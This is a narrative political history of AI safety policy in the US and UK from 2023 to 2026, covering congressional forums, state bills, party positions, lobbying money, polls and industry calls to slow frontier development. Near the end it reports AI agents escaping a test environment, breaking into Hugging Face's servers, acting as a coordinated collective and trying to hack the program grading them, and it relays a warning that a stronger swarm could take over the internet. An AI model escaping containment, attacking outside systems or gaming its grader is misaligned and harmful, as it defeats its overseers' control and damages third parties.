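On 6 December, Schumer held the eighth of his nine forums, titled "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios". Bengio, Russell and the head of MIRI attended, as did Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who thought fears of extinction were badly exaggerated. Schumer closed the forums to the press, so the public record consists mostly of statements the guests wrote in advance.

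He had already told reporters in October that some experts had said to him that catastrophe was "not such a worry", while others had said that it was. He concluded that with a danger so severe "we can't take the risk", and promised to give it serious attention. Like Sunak, he based his argument on how bad the disaster could be, without saying how likely it was. Congress passed no major law on AI that year.

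Other Democrats were less convinced. Senator Cory Booker of New Jersey said he was concerned about "those existential things" but more troubled that AI was already sorting people's job applications without their knowledge. Representative Ted Lieu of California had introduced a bill in April to stop the Pentagon from letting an AI launch a nuclear weapon on its own. In November, a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute pressed him to restrict open-source models, which anyone can download and alter, but he would not commit to doing so. He believed the people warning of extinction were sincere, but wondered why so few of them asked him to regulate biased facial recognition.

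### The advisers paid by a foundation

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, the main funder of work on AI risk, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023) summarised the findings in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*. The three senators Schumer relied on for AI legislation, Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Blumenthal had one who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked in the Departments of Defense, State and Homeland Security. This was legal under a 1970 law that lets nonprofits pay for staff on loan to the government.

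Open Philanthropy (2022) put the cost of the 2022 group at $2,869,940. The foundation's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It had committed $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation for years, had sat on OpenAI's board and was married to the president of Anthropic. An aide whose salary the foundation funded might therefore be helping to write rules for companies with close ties to it.

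A second Politico investigation, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, followed in December. It reported that the RAND Corporation, an old and respected think tank, had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year for work on AI and biosecurity, and had then played a crucial role in drafting Biden's order. One biosecurity researcher called the network "an epic infiltration". Another said constant repetition had led Washington to take existential risk for granted: "We skipped entirely over the body of risk research that asks, 'Is there risk?'" Both spoke anonymously because they feared losing grants. Robin Hanson, an economist and former effective altruist, said the money was "overwhelmingly lopsided" because technologists who disagreed had no comparable funding.

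Remco Zwetsloot ran the fellowship, first inside Open Philanthropy and then at a separate nonprofit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service. He answered the charge in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023). He said that Open Philanthropy had been "really hands-off", that fellows and their hosts chose what to work on, and that Horizon took no policy positions and refused money from donors who wanted specific policies. One fellow had helped run a programme of free Covid-19 tests. Most earned $105,000 a year, far less than an AI company would have paid them. He thought the government needed such people on its own staff and that fellowships were not a long-term solution.

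Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, defended concern about extinction from AI. He told Politico that people had also derided the foundation's work on pandemics as speculative before Covid-19. He argued that data about disasters that have not happened will always be limited, but that this does not make the worries unfounded. He said that experts disagreed and that he had "no desire to paper over it".

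Horizon's rules gave it more independence than its finances did. According to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which summarises tax filings, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave it $11.8 million in 2023, enough to cover more than four years at the $2.66 million Horizon had spent in its first year on its own. Donors can have influence without giving instructions if their interests are widely known, because people who share those interests will apply without being asked.

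The foundation's programme was still small compared with ordinary lobbying. According to Lazzaro, five big technology companies, including Amazon and Google, spent almost $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 24 times the cost of that year's fellows. The comparison is rough because the companies also lobbied on taxes and competition law, and an aide who drafts a senator's questions may have more effect than a lobbyist.

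Reporters established that the fellows worked in the right offices, but not that they changed anyone's mind. Booker and Lieu had heard the arguments and still gave priority to present harms. Schumer devoted one of nine forums to doomsday, and Biden's order was mostly about other subjects. The best evidence of influence is RAND's part in the order, whose text gave officials a reporting rule that people worried about catastrophe wanted. Funding probably helped put loss of control on the agenda in Washington without pushing other subjects off it.

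The reports did lasting damage anyway. Opponents of an AI safety proposal could now ask who had paid for it, and the Washington Examiner was still scrutinizing Horizon in 2025, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*.

### Who gains from talk of extinction?

Many critics thought that the companies gained most from the warnings. A company that warns that its product might destroy the world is also telling investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful. The warnings may also distract legislators from rules on bias, privacy and copyright that would cost the companies money now. Researchers later tested this claim in experiments. The warnings can also justify licences that keep out competitors. If the tests and lawyers for a licence cost $10 million, a company that spends $1 billion on a model would hardly notice, but a start-up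 with $5 million in the bank would have to close.

Some of the companies' behaviour fitted this cynical account, since they warned about future systems while resisting rules on present ones. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May, and *Time* magazine reported in June that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act that would have applied to its own models. Hanson offered a less sinister explanation for the wish to restrict access, though restriction also served the companies' interests. Many effective altruists, he said, sincerely believed that a few closely watched companies would be safer than many, so they were "not that eager" to reduce the concentration of power in the industry.

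But the charge does not explain where the fear came from. I. J. Good described an intelligence explosion in 1965, and Brad Sherman warned Congress in 2003, before any of these companies existed. Altman wrote his sentence about the greatest threat to humanity several months before he helped found OpenAI. Bengio and Russell were academics, and Hinton had left Google that May so he could speak freely. Meta's leaders did not sign the statement, and the company, which gave away its models, had the most to lose from limits on open-source AI.

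Signing a warning about extinction would also have been a strange way to avoid regulation. Tobacco and oil companies spent decades denying that their products were dangerous, because admitting it invites regulation. A company that compares its work to nuclear war gives its opponents a strong argument for shutting it down. It was harder for Altman and Amodei to explain why they kept building the technology if they believed what they had signed. They usually answered that somebody less careful would build it if they stopped, which is the same reasoning that governments had used about China.

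People who warn of a danger may profit from the fear of it, as fire-alarm salesmen do, but the danger can still be real. It is more useful to ask who would gain from each rule. Biden's reporting duty applied only to companies training the very largest models, so it burdened the leaders and not start-ups, and it is hard to see it as a gift to OpenAI. A licence that every developer needed would have deserved much more suspicion. Sunak's voluntary testing suited the companies best, since they could earn credit for openness and keep the final decision on every release.

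Some who work on present harms have since moved away from the claim that long-term risk is merely a distraction. In *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but objects that superintelligence and AGI receive "outsized attention" while highly capable models already need urgent rules. Many who signed the 2023 letters agree that these models need urgent rules.

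## AI safety becomes a party question in the United States, 2024 to spring 2026

In April 2024, two Republican senators suggested requiring AI companies to get a government licence before releasing their most powerful models. Ten months later, the vice president, also a Republican, told an audience in Paris that he had not come to talk about AI safety. The party's leaders had turned against safety rules, but many Republican legislators and most Republican voters had not. Democrats, meanwhile, had recently blocked the strongest AI safety bill in the country.

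### Two Senate texts

On 16 April 2024, the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King wrote to Chuck Schumer's Senate working group on AI. They asked it to guard against "extreme risks" from the use of AI to develop biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. Their proposal covered future models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in Joe Biden's executive order. A company would have to tell an oversight body before it began training such a model, protect the model from theft, and get a licence before releasing it. Officials could let anyone download a low-risk model but restrict a riskier one to vetted customers.

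The senators' framework went much further than Biden's order, which gave nobody the power to stop a release. But it left out the evasion of human control, which Biden had listed as an example of serious risk. Licensing officials would have considered only the four kinds of weapon, so a model that deceived its own developers might still have qualified for a license if it refused to help terrorists. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), MIRI praised the outline but asked the senators to add the difficulty of controlling autonomous systems, which could cause a catastrophe even when the people using them meant well.

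The senators did not explain the omission. Most of the officials and studies they cited addressed misuse by terrorists or hostile states, a subject on which Congress already had agencies to consult. In December they turned the outline into a bill, the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, according to Senator Maggie Hassan's office (*Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*). It would have set up an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Romney retired within weeks, and the bill expired when that Congress ended.

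The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, made up of Schumer, another Democrat and two Republicans, published its roadmap on 15 May 2024. The introduction listed "potential doomsday scenarios" among the group's reasons for forming. But the group's forum on that subject, called "Risk, Alignment, and Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios" in December 2023, appeared in the roadmap under the blander title "Safeguarding Against AI Risks", though the senators may only have wanted a shorter one.

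Schumer's group dealt with AGI in two items under national security. It asked Senate committees to define AGI, to estimate "both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and to base policy on the answer. White House officials had skipped this step in 2016. The group did not name a committee to do the work or set a deadline. It did put a figure on funding, endorsing at least $32 billion a year for AI innovation outside defence.

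Miller and Hendrix (2024), in *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*, collected reactions to the roadmap. Companies such as IBM responded most favorably. According to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI's existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024), the group had "largely sidestepped" the threat to humanity, and a handful of lawmakers planned to press the matter. One of them, Romney, complained that nobody in the United States had yet restricted actions that could have "existential" consequences.

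### Democrats against a Democratic bill

The fiercest fight over AI safety in 2024 was among California Democrats. Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million and took more than 10^26 operations to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut the model down, hire outside auditors, and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms". These included weapons of mass destruction, and mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from crimes a model committed on its own.

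Wiener's bill did not require licences, and on that point it was milder than what Romney and Moran had suggested in Washington. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called it the "bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*.

Prominent Democrats attacked it anyway. The House Science Committee Democrats (2024) published a letter to Wiener from Zoe Lofgren, their senior member, who represents San Jose. She wrote that the bill was "heavily skewed toward addressing hypothetical existential risks" and neglected "demonstrable" ones such as misinformation, discrimination and job losses. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties.

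Lofgren's practical objections were stronger. The bill relied on testing standards that did not exist yet, so a company could not know whether it had complied. She also expected developers to stop giving models away if they could be liable for how other people used them, and she argued that nobody would build a business on a model that its maker could switch off at any time. Wiener narrowed the shutdown rule for open-source developers, and in August he dropped a proposed state regulator and the threat of perjury charges.

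Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the House, called the bill "well-intentioned but ill-informed", according to Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024). KQED, a San Francisco broadcaster, reported that Wiener might one day run against Pelosi's daughter for Pelosi's seat in Congress, and that Pelosi denied this was why she opposed the bill. London Breed, San Francisco's Democratic mayor and a longtime ally of Wiener's, also opposed it. Wiener replied that, apart from a ban on TikTok, Congress had passed no major technology regulation "since computers used floppy disks", according to GovTech's *Congressional Democrats Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. Elon Musk, who was campaigning for Donald Trump, supported the bill.

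The state Senate first passed the bill 32 to 1. In late August the Assembly passed it 48 to 16, and the Senate passed it again 30 to 9. Democrats held more than 60 of the Assembly's 80 seats, so at least a dozen of them voted against the bill or did not vote.

On 29 September Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed the bill. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a law aimed only at the largest models could give people "a false sense of security", because small specialised ones might prove just as dangerous. That is a reason to add rules for small models, but it does not show that large ones need none. He had a better argument against treating every use of a large model alike, since using one to draft birthday cards is less risky than using it to run a power station. But some dangers, such as help with a biological weapon, come from what a model can do, whatever setting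 a customer first uses it in.

Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe" and said he disagreed with those who saw no problem to solve. He also wrote that California might have to act alone if Congress did not act. Lofgren, by contrast, said in the House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto* (2024) that the federal government should handle the issue. Trump's advisers later made the same point to justify overriding the states.

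Party affiliation explains little of this. Newsom said California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and the Democrats who objected mostly represented the places where those companies paid wages and taxes. Many in their party also regarded discrimination and misinformation as the real problems with AI.

### "Radical Leftwing ideas"

The Republican Party formally adopted its election platform on 15 July 2024, while Californians were still arguing about Wiener's bill. The platform's section on AI, between those on cryptocurrency and space travel, is two sentences long. Republicans promised to repeal "Joe Biden's dangerous Executive Order", which they said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead.

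This passage describes only the order as dangerous. Trump himself had sounded more worried about AI in February, when he told Fox Business that it was "maybe the most dangerous thing out there".

The platform did not list the left-wing ideas. The phrase probably referred to Biden's guidance on discrimination, not to his requirement that companies report test results for the largest models. But Biden had put both in one order, so a promise to repeal it covered both. Adam Thierer, a critic of AI regulation, gave another explanation in the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*. He called the passage a backlash against Biden for making AI policy by decree without Congress.

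Some of the delegates who adopted the Republican platform wanted it to go further on AI. Broadband Breakfast's *GOP Base Remains Skeptical Toward AI* (2024) reported from the convention that many Republicans wanted a future Trump administration to deal with privacy, misinformation and the effect on workers. Democrats did not campaign on the dangers of AI. Their platform called for "rules of the road", according to GZERO Media, but Kamala Harris told her party's convention that she would make sure "America, not China, wins the competition for the 21st century".

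Trump revoked Biden's order, along with dozens of others, on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan and called for systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

### Vance in Paris

France hosted the third of the summits that Rishi Sunak had begun at Bletchley Park. The new vice president, JD Vance, spoke there on 11 February 2025 (*JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He told the other governments that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety", which had been the theme of Sunak's summit. He said that such summits were often "too self-conscious, too risk averse", and that restricting AI now would paralyse a promising technology and unfairly help the companies already in the lead.

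The Washington Times (2025) quoted Vance's most famous line, that the AI future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". He also promised that American AI would be free of ideological bias and said it would never replace human beings. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), an admiring opinion article, quoted his caveat that his message did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window", but Vance offered no plan for dealing with those concerns.

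Vance refused to sign the summit's closing statement, as Deseret News (2025) reported. Britain did not sign either, partly because its officials thought the text said too little about national security.

The speech is good evidence of how Vance wanted to appear to European regulators, many of whose rules he disliked for reasons unrelated to loss of control. He was less dismissive that May in an interview with *The New York Times*, where he said he had read *AI 2027*, a forecast by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which superintelligent machines may wipe out humanity. Asked whether the government might have to pause AI development, he said he did not know, and worried that China would continue. He seems to have thought the danger was worth discussing but that competition with China was decisive.

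### Two institutes change their names

Three days after the Paris speech, Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. Peter Kyle, the minister responsible in the Labour government that had replaced Sunak's Conservatives, called the change a logical step that would help to "unleash AI and grow the economy", according to Fortune (2025), which said this echoed Vance. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) gave the narrower reason that the new name better described work on "serious AI risks with security implications", such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse.

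Kyle's department announced that the institute would not focus on "bias or freedom of speech". He insisted that its work "won't change", but The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears of a shift from safety to national security. People concerned about discrimination had the most reason to object. The institute kept studying loss of control, and in July 2025 it helped launch a £15 million fund for research on keeping AI systems in line with human intentions.

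On 3 June 2025, the US Department of Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) said that for too long people had used "censorship and regulations" under "the guise of national security". The department also assigned the centre to test AI models for threats to national security.

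Officials were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Ten months earlier, Lofgren had used "demonstrable" to describe discrimination and misinformation, and had treated mass-casualty weapons as a hypothetical risk. In both cases the word referred to the dangers the speaker's own party took most seriously, and neither list included loss of control.

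The centre stayed in government and kept its voluntary testing agreements with companies. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie, writing for a group that lobbies for AI regulation, welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". He had an interest in describing the change that way, since a centre with support in both parties was harder to close. But he was right that Trump's officials had renamed the institute when they could have abolished it.

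### Ninety-nine to one

In May 2025, Republican leaders went further and put a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws into Trump's main tax and spending bill. The bill passed the House 215 to 214, with no Democratic support. The vote is weak evidence of members' views on AI, because they were also voting on taxes, health insurance and border security. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the ban and would have voted no if she had. She wrote that "we have no idea what AI will be capable of" in ten years, and that tying the states' hands could be dangerous.

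There is a reasonable case for preemption, the idea behind the ban. Companies sell the same model in every state, so 50 sets of rules would be expensive, especially for small firms, and the strictest state might set the rules for the whole country. But Congress had not written national rules to replace the state rules it wanted to block, so the ban would mostly have removed the law rather than simplified it.

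Forty state attorneys general from both parties opposed the ban, and so did 17 Republican governors led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, who had been Trump's press secretary. They mainly wanted to protect children, consumers and the powers of their states, and few mentioned the risk of AI escaping human control.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz tried to save the ban by tying it to federal money for broadband. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who wanted to protect children online and musicians from AI imitations, agreed with him on a five-year version with exceptions. She then changed her mind and proposed an amendment to remove the ban entirely. Before dawn on 1 July, senators voted 99 to 1 for her amendment, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina against.

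Fewer senators opposed preemption than the 99–1 vote suggests. Once the deal had collapsed and the ban was certain to fail, senators had nothing to gain by defending it, and even Cruz voted to delete his own proposal. The vote does show that Republican leaders could not hold their party together on the question. A 99–1 vote would be extremely unlikely on an issue that divides Americans by party, such as abortion.

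### Sacks and the "doomers"

David Sacks, a technology investor whom Trump had put in charge of AI policy, did more than any other official to associate concern about advanced AI with the administration's political opponents. On 9 August 2025 he wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". He argued that people who feared a rapid intelligence explosion had expected one company to pull far ahead and create a godlike machine, but that several companies had models of similar ability and were competing hard.

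Sacks had a point against the fear that one company would pull ahead of the others. But most of the people he called doomers were worried that no company would be able to control AI. Close competition does not make AI controllable, and in some models of a race it makes developers less careful.

In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, a year to the day after vetoing SB 1047. The law required developers of frontier models to publish how they assessed catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protected whistleblowers. It was weaker than SB 1047, with no compulsory audits or shutdown switch, and Anthropic supported it.

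In October Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, published an essay describing advanced AI as "a real and mysterious creature" that people should be somewhat afraid of. Sacks replied that the company was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means companies shape rules to serve themselves. He also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Dario Amodei answered that Anthropic had supported exempting companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from SB 53's main duties. That is a good reply to the charge about start-ups, though transparency rules also required little extra work from a company that already published much of the information.

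Critics on the left had made a similar accusation against OpenAI in 2023. Sacks added a party label by associating Anthropic with effective altruism and with the Biden administration, some of whose AI officials the company had hired. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The dispute was about who decides how the military uses AI, but Trump described it in culture-war terms, calling Anthropic a "radical left, woke company".

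The administration's written policy was less hostile to AI safety than its posts. In the July 2025 action plan, officials acknowledged that the inner workings of frontier models were "poorly understood". They recommended research on controlling and interpreting AI systems, and tests of the leading models for national security risks. An AI safety researcher might have made the same recommendations, though those pages rarely used the word "safety".

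### Left and right against superintelligence

Josh Hawley disagreed with Sacks, a fellow Republican. In September 2025 he told a conference of nationalist conservatives that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". He used "transhumanist revolution" to mean the ambition of some technologists to improve on human beings or replace them. Later that month he and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require companies to submit advanced AI systems to tests run by the Energy Department, including tests for loss of control. Anyone who deployed an advanced system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day.

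A Republican senator had thus sponsored a stricter bill than any Democratic governor had signed. But few other senators supported it, and it did not get a vote in 2025.

In October the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* brought together a more unusual alliance. It called for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that it could be done "safely and controllably". Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell signed. So did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck, Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral and former chairman of the joint chiefs of staff. Prince Harry and his wife, Meghan, also signed, and drew most of the headlines.

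These people had different objections to superintelligence. Some religious conservatives thought that building a mind greater than man's was an offence against human dignity, people on the left feared that a few billionaires would control it, and researchers feared that humans would lose control of it. They could all support a 30-word statement because it called for a ban without specifying the reasons. A treaty or law with inspectors and penalties would have put much more strain on their alliance.

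The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, who had all signed the extinction statement of May 2023, did not sign this one. A ban would have stopped the work their investors were funding.

### The money arrives

In August 2025 opponents of strict regulation launched Leading the Future, a network of political action committees (organisations that raise money and spend it on elections), with more than $100 million. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. The organisers wanted a single national policy in place of state laws. They modelled the network on Fairshake, a cryptocurrency group that had frightened many other candidates in 2024 by spending heavily against unfriendly ones from both parties.

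The organisers set up one committee to support Democrats and another to support Republicans. Their first target was Alex Bores, a Democratic member of New York's state assembly who was running for Congress. He had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, a frontier-model bill similar to SB 53. One of their advertisements attacked him over his former employer's work for immigration enforcement and did not mention AI safety. Presumably they thought Democratic voters in Manhattan would care more about deportations than about AI testing.

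Two former members of Congress, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First in November to oppose them. They hoped to raise $50 million, and they too created a separate committee for each party. In February 2026 Anthropic gave Public First's political arm $20 million. The first candidates the group promoted included two Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, who wanted tighter controls on selling AI chips to China. Meta was preparing to spend about $65 million of its own, mostly on state elections.

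The arrangement shows that professional fundraisers on both sides still thought they could win votes in both parties. But the money also made the subject more openly political. A legislator who sponsored a safety bill could now expect well-funded opposition and perhaps well-funded support. Public First, one source of that support, was backed by an AI company that Trump's officials had publicly attacked. Each side could now more easily accuse the other of fronting for a corporation.

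### What voters thought

Republican and Democratic voters differed much less about AI than their leaders did. The Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2025 whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned or more excited. Gallup asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed AI's development. Pew also asked whether people trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively.

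| Answer, 2025 | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 50% | 51% |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup) | 79% | 88% |
| Trust the United States to regulate AI effectively (Pew) | 54% | 36% |

Republicans and Democrats differ by nine percentage points on safety rules, and large majorities of both parties are on the same side. The only sizeable difference is about trust. That question was partly about who was running the government, so a Republican who trusted Trump and a Democrat who did not could want the same rule.

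None of these questions was about extinction or loss of control. Gallup's question also combined safety with data security, which almost everyone supports. People who agree with a pollster may not care enough about the issue to change their vote. The figures suggest that politicians were arguing over AI in 2025 but the public had not yet split along party lines.

### The White House against the states

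Trump returned to preemption in November 2025 and asked Congress for "one Federal Standard". House Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence act, but too many of their members objected. Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, was as outspoken against the plan as any Democrat and was preparing AI legislation for his state.

Trump then acted without Congress, by executive order. A leaked November draft described SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose a catastrophic risk. The phrase was not in the final order, which he signed on 11 December, and his advisers singled out Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. They did not explain the change. A fight over "woke" software was probably easier to win among Republicans than one over whether companies should disclose catastrophic risks.

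An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so Trump used his to put pressure on the states. He told the attorney general to set up a team to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous. States with laws on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked Sacks and the White House science adviser to draft a bill for Congress that would override state AI laws, except those on child safety.

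Eight days later New York's Democratic governor, Kathy Hochul, defied the White House by signing the RAISE Act. She signed on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's milder law, which was a partial win for the companies.

Not all Republican states followed the Trump White House either. In Utah, one of the most Republican states in the country, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed that frontier developers publish safety plans. The White House told the state's senators in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to his bill, which then failed.

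The White House published its legislative framework, only a few pages long, on 20 March 2026. It asked Congress not to create a new federal regulator and to stop states from regulating the development of AI, on the grounds that this was a matter of interstate commerce and national security. States would keep their general laws on fraud and on protecting children. Most of the framework was about children, electricity bills, creators' rights, censorship and jobs. The White House also wanted security agencies to have enough technical knowledge to understand frontier models, but it proposed no safety tests that developers would have to pass.

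That same week Blackburn circulated her own draft, with Trump's name in its title. It too would have replaced many state laws with a national standard, but it would have given AI developers a legal duty to prevent foreseeable harm to users. Democrats objected to losing state laws in exchange for so little, and Republicans still had not agreed on what a national standard should require. Congress had passed neither version by the end of the spring.

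## AI companies ask for restraint and politicians divide, June to December 2026

In the spring of 2026, Republicans in Congress still could not agree on a national AI law, and David Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of spreading fear to win favourable rules. Blaming one company became harder in September, when the heads of the four biggest AI developers all said that progress should slow down. Three of those companies had backed the 2023 statement on extinction, which contained no particular request, but this time their leaders supported a specific plan, parts of which needed the government's help.

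### An order that divided the White House

On 2 June 2026 Donald Trump signed an executive order inviting companies to let the government test their most capable models and to give it early access to those with advanced hacking abilities. Taking part was voluntary. The week before, he had pulled the order at the last minute. According to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, it was revived by Susie Wiles, who ran the White House staff, together with Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Sacks had tried to stop the order but afterwards presented it as a win.

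Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House the year before, called the order a major win for the administration's "safety contingent" but also a mistake. He thought officials were building what they would need for a licensing system, and he objected that they had classified how the tests would work. He had reason to doubt that the scheme would stay voluntary, since OpenAI promised within days to comply and no company would want to be the only one to refuse a safety test.

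Another policy analyst, Dave Kasten, considered the order's 30-day review period a reasonable compromise but pointed out that testing a model before its public release does little about a model that company staff are already using. Anthropic had released its Mythos model to its own staff about a month before the government knew of it.

Two days after the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft of a national AI law. A frontier developer would have to hire licensed outside auditors to judge whether it was doing enough about catastrophic risks. In exchange, states would lose the power to regulate AI model development for three years. Transformer called it the best and most serious AI safety bill yet, but doubted that it would pass. House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a success before the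 November elections, and Republican leaders were sceptical too.

### The companies ask for brakes

In the same week, Anthropic argued that the world should be able to slow or temporarily stop the development of frontier AI if necessary. Its reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. This is the current name for the process behind I. J. Good's intelligence explosion. The company said it might come sooner than most institutions were prepared for, but added that "we are not there yet". Anthropic's model Claude was already writing more than 80% of the company's code.

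Having the option to pause AI development would not commit governments to a pause, but they would need to know who was training what and be able to check that a rival had really slowed down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubted that governments could move fast enough. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, who needs a whole day to say hello.

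OpenAI asked for less in June, when it proposed that a federal body be required to evaluate the most capable models but not be allowed to "approve or block deployments". In 2023, Sam Altman had asked the Senate to create that power.

In July, 1,171 employees at the AI companies went further. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan. They explained that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, which anticipated the reply Sacks gave two months later.

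Congress paid little attention at first. Politicians who wanted action mostly cited a break-in in July, when more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported similar hacks by their own systems. In August Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, and some colleagues called for a hearing with the companies' executives. Irwin (2026) complained in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* that the Senate was still away in early September, because its August recess lasted until the 14th.

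### "We must slow the pace"

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Four days later his former boss agreed with part of the complaint in a published essay.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind about the speed of AI development. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group and trying to hack the program that graded them. The damage was small because the agents were not very capable. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions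 of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, with ways to verify it.

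Amodei did not ask anyone to stop training models. He also defended his lack of enthusiasm for the pause that campaigners had wanted in 2023. He wrote that it was unclear then how anyone would use the extra time, because the models were too weak to deceive or scheme. Studying them for such behaviour, he said, would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

This answer works well for laboratory research but poorly for government, because inspection methods, auditors and agreements with China all take years to prepare. Governments could have started on them in 2023 without first seeing a model scheme. In July, the employees complained that the world still lacked these tools.

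The four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a span of nine hours, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, reported that Altman and Elon Musk were among those who backed Amodei. ABC News (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that carrying out a slowdown would be harder than agreeing to one.

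Some critics of the industry distrusted Anthropic as an advocate of a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race was dangerous and that regulation could change it, but observed that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned why its chief executive, Amodei, should decide the speed. Amodei had written that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Anthropic has an interest in the plan because a company that is ahead stays ahead if everybody slows down together. That doesn't make the plan wrong, but it is a strong argument for letting somebody outside the industry set the pace.

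### Trump, Sacks and Johnson

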